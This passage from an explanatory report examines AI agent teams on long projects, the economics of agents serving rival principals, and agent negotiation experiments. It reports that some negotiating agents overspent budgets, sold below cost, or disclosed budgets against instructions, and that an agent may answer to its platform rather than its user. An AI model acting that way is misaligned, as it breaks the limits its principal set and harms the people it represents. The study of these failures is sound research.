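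This supports Cemri and colleagues' suspicion that teamwork does not simply improve with ability. It also shows that measures of activity can be misleading. An importer that counted merged proposals would have rated the later teams a success, although nobody would have wanted to play the games they made.

### Three long projects

Reports of what agent teams have built on long projects are more impressive than most of these test results. The best-documented reports come from Anthropic staff using the company's own models. The table gives the main figures. The cost of the two proofs is an estimate based on the number of tokens the agents wrote.

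| Project | Agents | Time | Cost | Human direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, February 2026 | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher set the goal and built the tests | 100,000 lines of code that can build Linux but cannot fully replace existing compilers |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | Dozens | 11 days | About $240,000 for output | One researcher occasionally set priorities | Complete computer-checked proof, 13 million lines |
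| Second proof, November 2026 | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About $80,000 for output | Goals and roles at the start, then only automatic reminders | Complete computer-checked proof, one-seventh as long |

The estimates use the price of $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They leave out the tokens the agents read, so they understate the total cost. In the compiler project, agents read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote.

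Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents, with no lead agent, wrote a compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Each agent claimed a task by placing a text file in a shared folder. When it finished the task, it merged its changes and removed the file. A program then started a fresh agent, which chose the next task. Some agents had ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicated code or keeping the documentation up to date.

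Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' working environment and did not direct them from hour to hour. He found or wrote tests, kept their output short so that it would not fill an agent's context window, and added stricter checks when new features began to break old ones. He warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The $20,000 does not include his time.

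The project also shows how a team can lose its advantage over a single agent. As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which is effectively one enormous test. They all ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files and gave the new compiler a random selection. The agents now ran into different faults and could work in parallel again.

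The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites and compiled several large programs. It still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generated ran more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several weaknesses but only partly succeeded. In a review relayed by Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed by the compiler's code and concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over implementation.

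The agents translated Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form in which the computer program Lean can check every step. The theorem is that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected the translation to take years. Anthropic reports that the agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

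The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that kept every statement in a shared graph, linked to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could see which pieces were ready to work on and search for results that others had already proved. A better record of the work helped these agents more than a chief executive helped the game builders, although the projects differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison.

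Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people supplied very little of the mathematics. They commented on priorities and wrote the one-line statement of the theorem. But the agents had a published argument to follow and libraries of proved results to build on, including 106 files they adapted from two earlier projects. The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false statements early.

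The agents were worse at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for one major step, which they finished that evening. A manager's plan for other work based on that forecast would have been badly wrong, even though the agents' work went well.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a repetition with one lead agent and 999 helpers. The agents worked without Prove2Me and with no researcher steering them. Each had its own isolated computer with no internet access, and they claimed tasks and exchanged notes through an ordinary shared database.

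The team did not start from nothing. Anthropic gave it:

- 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones, each with a one-line description
- the definitions those statements use
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof
- 47 smaller results already proved in the September project
- Lean and its main library of mathematics

The instructions told the lead agent to divide the work and the helpers to expect assignments from it. During the run, the lead agent received 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue.

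The drop from 11 days to 28.7 hours does not measure the benefit of a larger team, because the second team had this head start and also used a newer model. Its agents wrote only a third as many tokens, so they had less to write or wasted less, and having more agents would not by itself explain either. Time fell to about a ninth while the number of agents rose more than tenfold, if "dozens" means fewer than a hundred.

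The run does show that a team of this size can work on one connected project. Kim and colleagues tested no more than nine agents, and their fitted trend implied that ten would need about 157 turns of reasoning, compared with seven for a single agent. Among 1,000 agents, there are 499,500 possible pairs that could talk to each other. A database reduces the need for direct communication, because an agent can look up a finished result without asking whoever produced it. Hardware was another obstacle. More than half of Anthropic's runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

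### How many agents people direct at work

Records of daily use suggest much smaller numbers. OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday, or about 25 hours. That could be three agents running throughout one person's working day or a single agent running day and night.

An average like this can hide large differences between people. If one researcher in a group of ten ran 22 days of agent work and the other nine ran one day each, the average would still be 3.1 days. The researchers also work for a company that develops the agents, pays for the computing and has strong reasons to try them out.

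Three agents is well below the twelve that one person could supervise in the earlier example. One possible reason is that agents need help as well as checking. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents needed help or failed on 54% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. As an invented example, suppose an agent spends an hour on such a task, every result takes ten minutes to check, and helping with an unsuccessful one takes another thirty. Each task then takes an average of 26 minutes of human time, about 16 of them spent helping, so one person can keep up with only two agents.

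Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how the company's staff try to protect their own time. One engineering leader took over a large backlog. Some agents rated how complex each unassigned item was, while others wrote code for the easier ones. At first, people reviewed every decision. They then taught the agents to raise only decisions with difficult trade-offs and to ask questions in batches.

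Other teams have an agent that only decides what deserves a person's attention, or they limit how much work agents may do in a day so that people can keep up with the reviews. Engineers have let agents handle 500 bug fixes independently, but only after simpler work had gone well. These accounts support the theory that human attention limits how much a principal can delegate more than the number of available agents does. However, they come from an article that promotes a product for working with agents, and they include no error rates, so they don't show how many mistakes people miss when they check only the exceptions.

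### Why checkable projects say little about ordinary business

A computer can recognise a good result for the compiler and the proofs, but not for most business tasks. Suppose an agent's attempt at a proof succeeds one time in ten. If twenty attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and Lean can identify it. If the importer asks for twenty plans to enter a new market and one in ten would work, it probably receives a good plan, but no program can identify which one it is.

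Checking also stops mistakes from accumulating. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, an unchecked proof would contain about three false steps on average and have a 5% chance of containing none. Lean rejected faulty steps before other agents could rely on them. People had to check that the final statement was Fermat's theorem, but they did not have to read 13 million lines, so human review hardly limited the team.

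Fermat's theorem also has an exact meaning, which "find a trustworthy supplier" does not. A failed proof wastes some computing, but a contract signed with the wrong factory may be impossible to undo. Unlike the truth of a theorem, a factory's prices and promises can change while the agents are still comparing them.

The fantasy games suggest that agent teams do worse without a good test. Opus 4.6, the model behind the working compiler, was also among the models whose teams built bad games. The comparison is rough, because the compiler team had two weeks and the game teams had only 12 hours. But the compiler's agents could find out within minutes that a change had broken something, and the game agents had no comparable way to check whether a person would enjoy playing.

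Firms also choose which projects to write up, and the failed first attempts at Fermat's theorem became public as part of an account of a later success. A lecturer at UT Austin told students that the compiler "proves capability—not that sixteen agents are the default coding team."

Some office work comes close to these conditions. The importer can match invoices against delivery records, or move its accounts to new software and compare the totals before and after. It can add agents to such jobs as long as the work divides into separate parts. When choosing a supplier, it can have agents collect prices and certificates in parallel and use a program to check some of the results, but someone at the firm still has to judge whether the factory will keep its promises.

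## Theory: what happens when agents serve rival principals

The importer can rewrite its own agents' instructions, but it has to guess what a factory's or a competitor's agents will do. Those agents react to what they expect from the importer. A principal can sometimes gain by giving its agent a goal that differs from its own, because this changes how others respond. Economists call this strategic delegation, and they developed the theory for human agents such as lawyers, managers and union negotiators.

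### Bargaining through an agent who cannot give way

Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) described two ways an agent can strengthen its principal's position in a negotiation. The agent may carry instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, as long as the other side can see this. Or the agent may have incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a damaged car more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

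In the lamp negotiation, the importer would pay up to $12 and the factory would accept $8. If the factory can see that the importer's agent has no authority to pay more than $8.50, and that nobody can raise the limit in time, its best choice is to accept $8.50. The importer then keeps $3.50 of the $4 surplus. But if the factory has already ordered its own agent to refuse anything below $11.50, no price satisfies both agents, and the principals lose the whole $4. Schelling noted that all such tactics run this risk of stalemate.

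The risk may be greater with AI agents. A principal usually wants a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is, but an employer can shape a person's preferences only so far. Hadfield and Koh point out that designers can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. If every principal chooses a stubborn agent, the resulting race to the bottom could destroy surplus.

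Agents can also make threats believable. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, gives the example of a monopolist that wants to keep a competitor out. Say it earns $1,000 a week alone, $400 if it shares the market and $100 in a price war. Once the competitor has entered, sharing earns the monopolist more than fighting, so the competitor ignores the threat of a price war. But if the competitor can see that the monopolist has handed its pricing to an agent that will fight any newcomer, it stays out and there is no price war. Vickers concludes that firms that aim for maximum profit do not always earn the most.

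### Why a firm might reward sales instead of profit

Two firms, A and B, make identical lamps at no cost. Each decides how many to sell, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total. If B sells q lamps, A earns most by selling (120 − q)/2, and the same rule holds for B. Both firms follow this rule when each sells 40 lamps, which makes the price $40 and earns each firm $1,600.

Now A openly instructs its agent to pursue profit plus a $30 bonus for every lamp sold. The agent's best quantity rises to (150 − q)/2, which is 15 lamps more than before, however many B's agent sells. B's agent still pursues profit alone, so it responds by selling only 30 lamps, while A's agent sells 60. The price falls to $30, and A earns $1,800 to B's $900, but A gains only because B's agent sells less.

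B's owner can use the same trick. When both owners choose their bonuses with the other in mind, each settles on $24 a lamp.

| Bonus | A sells | B sells | Price | A earns | B earns | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | $40 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $3,200 |
| $30 a lamp for A's agent | 60 | 30 | $30 | $1,800 | $900 | $4,050 |
| $24 a lamp for both agents | 48 | 48 | $24 | $1,152 | $1,152 | $4,608 |

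Both owners would earn more if neither paid a bonus. But if only one owner dropped the bonus, that owner would earn $1,024 instead of $1,152, so both keep paying it. Compared with a market without bonuses, buyers gain $1,408 and the two firms together lose $896.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, proved the general result for owners who pay managers according to a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Their version needs some production cost, because revenue would otherwise equal profit. The example here therefore rewards lamps sold instead of revenue. A monopolist has no competitor to influence, so it wants its manager to maximise profit. Owners with many competitors also reward managers almost entirely for profit. In the lamp example, the equilibrium bonus falls from $24 with two firms to about $10.70 with ten and $1.20 with a hundred.

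The effect reverses when firms compete on price. A firm will sell less if it sees that a competitor is committed to selling more, but it will lower its price if it sees that a competitor is committed to a low price. An owner therefore wants its agent to be visibly reluctant to cut prices. For example, suppose the two firms' lamps differ slightly, so that each firm sells 60 lamps, minus its own price in dollars, plus half the other's price. If both agents pursue profit, each charges $40 and each firm earns $1,600. If the owners instead choose their instructions strategically, in equilibrium each tells its agent to treat every sale as if it cost $5.45. Both agents then charge $43.64, and each firm earns about $1,666.

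This time the firms gain at the buyers' expense. The owners have made no agreement, and neither has threatened to punish a later price cut, the threat that usually sustains collusion. Strategic delegation thus helps customers if firms commit to quantities, for example by booking factory capacity months ahead, and harms them if firms commit to prices.

### Instructions that rivals can see and owners cannot change

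A hidden bonus would only hurt firm A. B would expect A to sell 40 lamps and would sell 40 itself. A's agent, motivated by its $30 bonus, would sell 55, which would lower the price to $25 and A's profit to $1,375.

A bonus that A can cancel is no better. Once B has committed to selling only 30 lamps, A would like to cancel the bonus and have its agent sell 45 at $45 each, for a profit of $2,025. If B knows that A can do this, B has no reason to cut back to 30.

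Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts generally cannot commit an agent if the agent shares its principal's preferences over income and effort and some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing it. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. Terms that a firm adopts for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk with an employee, may then commit the employee as a side effect. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, found that even when a commitment is visible, slight noise in what a rival observes can remove the advantage of moving first. A rival that is already sure what the first mover will do dismisses a surprising signal as noise, so the first mover gains nothing by doing anything surprising. *Unobserved Delegation* describes cases where hidden delegation still helps because the parties meet repeatedly or have some chance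 of seeing each other's arrangements.

Fershtman and Judd defended their assumption that rivals know each other's incentives by noting that firms seldom change managers' contracts and that competitors would learn about them through repeated dealings. This defence is weaker for AI agents, because the importer can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute without anyone outside the firm noticing. To make a commitment believable, the importer needs something outside its control to fix the instructions, such as a trading platform that publishes an agent's spending limit and locks it for a week.

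If a platform supplies the agent, the importer also has to ask whose interests the agent serves. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) notes that such an agent may answer to the platform and that the problem of certifying its loyalty is still unsolved.

### When obedient agents still leave their principals badly off

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) examines how well principals do with the agents they have, not how they choose those agents. It models each situation as two games with the same moves, which only the agents can make. Each combination of moves has one set of payoffs based on the goals the agents actually pursue (the agent game) and another based on what the principals want (the principal game).

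In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but if both choose the same road, congestion lowers its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. A car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other takes the motorway, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beach road. Both therefore take the motorway and get 3 each. If one had taken the beach road, the average would have been 4.

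Sourbut and colleagues measure four things that affect the result, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it captures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | A car that prefers the motorway scores low if its passenger prefers the beach |
| Individual capability | How much of what it could gain, given what the others do, an agent achieves | With the other car on the beach road, a car can get between 0 and 6, so one that averages 4.5 scores 0.75 |
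| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match one another | Two cars score 1 only if they rank every outcome the same way |
| Collective capability | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best average | Cars that average 3.5 are halfway from 3 to 4 and score 0.5 |

Principals can do badly even when each agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal and perfectly capable. Suppose two importers' agents use the same freight-booking site. If both query it moderately, each principal gains $100. If one queries it constantly while the other holds back, the first agent's principal gains $101 and the other gains nothing. If both query it constantly, the site becomes very slow and each principal gains $1. Constant querying by both is the only equilibrium, so each principal gains $99 less than if both agents had held back. Sourbut and colleagues proved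 that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst outcomes.

Agents can reach a bad outcome even when their principals have nearly identical goals. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and each principal receives the lower number in dollars. If the numbers differ, the principal whose agent named the lower one gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Both principals mostly want the lower number to be high. Yet 99 is the best reply to 100, 98 is the best reply to 99, and so on down, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to name 2.

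If agents are perfect on both individual measures and fully able to cooperate, they reach an outcome that nobody can improve for one principal without harming another. That outcome may not have the highest total value, because the agents may weigh the principals' interests unequally. For example, one deal may bring the importer $100 and the factory $20, while another brings them $50 and $30. If the factory's agent counts each dollar as ten points and the importer's agent counts it as one, the first deal gets a combined score of 300 and the second gets 350. The agents choose the second, although it is worth $40 less in total.

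The main theorem puts an upper limit on how much the principals can lose. This limit is the sum of the agents' misalignment with their principals, the agents' individual mistakes, the gains they miss by failing to cooperate, and a correction for unequal weights. An importer that buys a more obedient agent reduces only one part of this sum. Mistakes can also matter more than they would with a single agent, because however small they are, there are games in which they take the agents from the best outcome almost to the worst.

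Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations, with 25 random games of about ten outcomes at each setting. The games do not represent any real market, and no AI model played them. The principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data, because judging an agent's capability means comparing what it achieved with what it could have achieved, and the importer's file of completed deals does not contain the better deals that its agent missed.

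### Contests and the race to adopt agents

Two importers compete for a contract worth $12,100 to either. Each puts effort into its bid, for example by preparing tailored offers, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes the model as well suited to market competition, because extra effort always improves a firm's chances, but by less and less.

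The prize is worth V, and the two firms make efforts x and y at costs of c and d per unit. The first firm's expected gain is V·x/(x+y) − c·x. It adds effort until the last unit brings in as much as it costs, which happens when V·y/(x+y)² = c. The same condition for the second firm is V·x/(x+y)² = d. Dividing one equation by the other gives x/y = d/c, so a firm whose effort costs a tenth as much as its rival's makes ten times the effort. A firm with probability p of winning spends V·p(1−p) and has an expected gain of V·p².

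When both firms have the same costs, each wins half the time, spends V/4 and has an expected gain of V/4, or $3,025. If an AI agent cuts the first firm's cost of effort to a tenth, that firm wins 10 times in 11. Its expected gain rises to 100V/121, or $10,000, before it pays for the agent, and the other firm's expected gain falls to V/121, or $100. In the table, K is the price of an agent, and a unit of effort costs $1 without an agent.

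| Who has an agent | First firm's chance | First firm's gain | Second firm's gain | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 1/2 | $3,025 | $3,025 | 6,050 |
| First firm only | 10/11 | $10,000 − K | $100 | 11,000 |
| Both firms | 1/2 | $3,025 − K | $3,025 − K | 60,500 |

A firm whose competitor has no agent gains by adopting one if the agent's cost, K, is below $6,975. If the competitor already has one, the firm gains only if K is below $2,925. Between these two prices, one firm adopts an agent and the other does better to go without and accept its small chance of success. If the price falls below $2,925, each firm adopts an agent whatever the other does, so the first firm loses its advantage and both end up K worse off than if neither had adopted.

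*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies the same reasoning to academic careers, where research assistants compete as if in a tournament. A professor who uses AI to increase one assistant's visible output harms every other assistant's prospects. In this model, the race is the only Nash equilibrium.

When both firms in the table have agents, they produce ten times as much effort as when neither does, but spend the same amount on the contest, apart from the price of the agents. Customers may benefit if the extra effort leads to better offers, but if it leads to more paperwork, someone has to read it. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in applications for research funding that has been linked to AI, which may bring the cost of applying close to zero.

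A bystander, a person without an agent in a market where others have them, does worse as more competitors adopt agents. Against one competitor with an agent, a bystander still wins one time in 11. Against two, the bystander's best choice is to stop competing, because the competitors make so much effort that the bystander's first dollar of effort would raise expected winnings by only 20 cents. This follows from the version of the contest for any number of contestants in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026). The bystander's loss is an externality of the competitors' decisions to adopt agents.

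A weak agent may be enough to prevent most of that loss. If the second firm's agent cuts its cost to a fifth, while the first firm's agent cuts its own cost to a tenth, the second firm wins one time in three and its expected gain is $1,344 instead of $100. That supports the case for giving everyone access to a basic agent, one of the remedies discussed in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). Another is to use credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar ability. According to the paper, a solution is unlikely to come easily, but agents are also likely to help people against online platforms, which already have great power over their users.

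These results depend heavily on the assumed tenfold cost advantage. If an agent cut costs by only a tenth, the firm without one would still win 47% of the time and expect to gain about $2,715. But in contests where the greatest effort wins outright, such as speed races between trading firms, even a tiny lead can win the whole prize.

### How agents can create value for both sides

Agents can also make trades possible that would not otherwise happen, which creates value instead of dividing a prize of fixed size. An order of 100 lamps gives the importer and the factory a combined surplus of $400 before the cost of arranging it. If finding each other and agreeing terms takes $500 of staff time, they won't trade. If agents can do the same work for $20, the trade leaves a net gain of $380. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to reduce such costs substantially and to intensify competition between sellers,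 because a buyer's agent can compare many more offers. They leave open whether agents that all search at once would cause enough congestion to cancel the gain.

Bystanders can share in these benefits. If a shop lowers its public price because shoppers' agents compare it with others, people who shop for themselves pay the lower price too, unless the shop finds a way to fund the discounts that attract agents by charging these people more. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) found something similar when people negotiated in groups and could hand their decisions to an AI agent. The agents made better proposals, which helped everyone in the group. People without an agent averaged a surplus of 0.218, slightly more than the 0.201 for those who used one.

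People may then have an incentive to adopt too few agents, rather than too many as in a contest. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) models agents that receive an extra reward for cooperating. When only one side uses such an agent, both sides have lower costs than when neither does, but the side without it sometimes benefits more.

### Commitments that make cooperation possible

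Strategic delegation can also help both sides if agents commit themselves to dealing fairly. Suppose the importer and a factory trade only once. If both are honest, each earns $3,000. If only one cheats, it earns $5,000 and the other earns nothing. If both cheat, each earns $1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both cheat.

In 2004 Tennenholtz showed how programs could avoid this outcome if each could read the other's code before acting. Both principals submit the same short program, which compares the other side's code with its own, then acts honestly if they match and cheats if they don't. Two copies are honest with each other, and each principal earns $3,000. If one principal submits anything else, the other side's program cheats, and the principal that deviated earns at most $1,000. The matching programs are therefore a Nash equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

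The simplest version is fragile because it compares the programs' text, so an extra space in one program would make the two cheat each other. Hadfield and Koh describe newer versions by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer in which each agent instead predicts what the other will do. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends the idea to parties with private information. Their programs can reveal this information on the condition that the other side does the same, which sometimes allows full cooperation where revealing it unconditionally would not.

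The theory also permits bad outcomes. Two programs that always cheat are in equilibrium, and competing sellers could use matching programs to keep prices high. The theory is hard to apply to today's agents because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a short program. Each side would also need proof that the other was running the code it had shown.

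A simpler commitment is to use an agent that cannot cheat. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population in which people meet in random pairs. Each person chooses either an AI that always cooperates or one that leaves them free to decide whether to cooperate, and each can see which AI the other has chosen. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who want to deal honestly with an honest partner but cannot tell who is honest.

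Suppose, with the payoffs above, that conditional cooperators value a mutually honest trade as if it were worth another $3,000. Without AI, they are honest only if they expect at least half of the others to be honest. If conditional cooperators make up a third of the population, everyone cheats and earns $1,000. Once the constrained AI is available, 60% of the conditional cooperators adopt it, and the rest deal honestly with adopters. Average earnings rise to $1,160 for conditional cooperators and $1,800 for selfish people, who can now cheat the adopters.

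Everyone benefits from the constrained AI at first, but selfish people benefit most. Ao and Wu assume that preferences become more common over time if they earn people more money. The share of conditional cooperators then falls to a sixth of the population, at which point nobody uses the constrained AI and everyone cheats again. Hendrycks argued that AI systems with fewer moral constraints may outcompete others because they can exploit more opportunities. In Ao and Wu's model, the constraint is useful and disappears only because it gradually reduces the number of people who want it.

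That outcome is a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast, because the model is not based on data and does not indicate how quickly preferences would change. However, the result holds under small changes in the technology. If people can see the other side's AI only 80% of the time, conditional cooperators decline to about 21% of the population. If the constraint fails one time in ten, the AI remains attractive for longer and their share falls further, to 15.5%.

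A right to refuse a deal could make more difference. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the constrained AI and refuses to trade with anyone who has not, so even selfish people must accept the constraint to trade. Everyone earns $3,000, and conditional cooperators do not decline. Other equilibria with the same right still favour selfish people, and the theory does not determine which one a market would reach.

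## Experiments: agents bargaining for different people

A person who sends an AI agent to bargain has to choose a model and give it instructions. In the theory of strategic delegation, the principal gains its advantage through the instructions. But when researchers had agents trade for real people, the choice of model usually affected the results more than the instructions did.

### A market among colleagues

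Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran for a week in December 2025, in which agents traded its employees' belongings. The 69 volunteers each had $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Anthropic based each agent's instructions on these answers. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the people they represented.

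Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants answered a survey before they learned which version was real and how the versions differed. They then met to exchange the goods their agents had traded in the real version, where everyone had Opus.

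More than 500 items were on offer in the real version, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Even so, 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service.

The mixed versions show how much difference a better model made. The p-value in the table is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

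| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price for the same item, as seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price for the same item, as buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the average about $20, so two or three dollars was a large difference. In the most striking case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

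Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different goods. The estimates in the table are a better guide because they compare prices for the same item. They may still be too high, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but the agents found their own trading partners, and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. The survey also showed participants their results from all four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

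That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. Even if 70% of all such people preferred their Opus results, a test of this size would miss it about half the time. The survey therefore does not prove that better deals leave people no happier, but it suggests that the difference is hard to notice. In an ordinary market, people would see only one result and have nothing to compare it with.

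The participants were volunteers who worked together, which may have made them bargain more gently and judge fairness more generously. They also had little money at stake, and both models came from the same company. Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive, so the experiment provides little evidence of how large the gap would be between a shopper's agent and the agent of a firm whose business is selling.

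### Price gaps and expensive mistakes

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, compared nine models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families in simulated sales of products with real retail prices. They told the seller's agent what the product had cost its principal and told the buyer's agent its principal's budget. Each model bargained as both buyer and seller against all nine models, including itself. The 50 products came from a list of cars, electronic devices and homes.

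The researchers used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, as a baseline. Buyers paid 1% to 2% more when a weaker model replaced their agent, and sellers received 7% to 14% less when a weaker model replaced theirs.

The 14% is a fall in price, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as lost profit. Profit would fall by a larger percentage. Suppose a factory makes a lamp for $8 and sells it for $10. If its agent accepts 14% less, or $8.60, the profit falls from $2 to 60 cents, a drop of 70%.

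These percentages mostly reflect the prices of homes. The average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million, so the cheaper products hardly affect the result. The large difference between buyers and sellers may also come from how the researchers set up the negotiations, because in Project Deal a better model was worth about the same to both.

A seller's total profit depends on how many deals it closes as well as the price it gets. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit rate on the deals it closed, but it closed far fewer than GPT-4.1, which was willing to accept less. GPT-4.1's total profit was 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5, the weakest seller.

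Some agents also broke explicit limits. The researchers had told buyers' agents to reject any price above the budget and sellers' agents to reject any price below cost.

| Model | Rate of buying above budget | Rate of selling below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

In one case, a buyer had $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent negotiated the price down to $900 and accepted, overspending by $400. Such mistakes happened only when the budget was below the retail price. Some budgets were deliberately set too low for any sensible deal, so the agent should have walked away, but weak models often failed to do so. Some models kept haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until the negotiation reached its limit of 30 rounds.

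When the budget was generous, several models told the seller how much they could spend, although their instructions discouraged this. The seller then based its offers on that figure, and some buyers paid more than the list price.

Buyers' agents with the lowest budgets won discounts nearly nine percentage points larger than agents with the highest budgets did. Part of that gap arises because an agent that obeys a low budget can accept only low prices. But agents with high budgets also tended to accept the first price within their budget. The importer might therefore do better to give its agent a limit of $10 instead of $12. This would be a simple form of strategic delegation, but the importer would lose any deal between those prices.

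These models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The importer can still protect itself from such mistakes by having its bank or purchasing system refuse any payment above the limit.

### Whether skill at instructing an agent matters

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so no one could win by choosing a better model. Participants tested and revised their instructions in practice negotiations. The agents then negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer.

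The researchers used another model to score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy, for example) and dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics, for example). Agents with warmer instructions closed more deals but got less from each one. In the lease and job negotiations, the extra deals more than made up for this. To illustrate with made-up numbers, an agent that gains $3 from each deal and closes eight out of ten averages $2.40 per negotiation, while one that gains $4 but closes only half averages $2.

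Agents with more dominant instructions got more from the deals they closed, but the two sides together gained less. Dominance had no significant effect on how often they reached a deal.

The best all-round instructions told the agent to prepare before making an offer by working out its goals, the value of each term, its acceptable prices and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep this analysis hidden. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value it created, the 93rd for the value it kept and the 97th for how its opponents rated the experience.

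All the agents used the same model, so the competition shows that instructions can matter, but it is less clear which part of them does. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways, and the researchers did not test the same instructions with only the tone changed.

In Project Deal, by contrast, telling agents to bargain aggressively seems to have made little difference. Some participants had asked for a friendly agent, and others had told theirs to negotiate hard. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more for their goods, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive instructions did not significantly change the chance of a sale or the price that buyers paid. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that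 people's demographics and how they prompted their agents affected how well the agents performed.

One reason for the disagreement is that Project Deal was small. Anthropic estimated that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more per item, with a p-value of 0.778. That implies a margin of error of about $4, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as $3 or cost them more than $4. Having Opus saved buyers $2.45, which is well within that range. The experiment measured the effect of the model much more precisely than the effect of the instructions.

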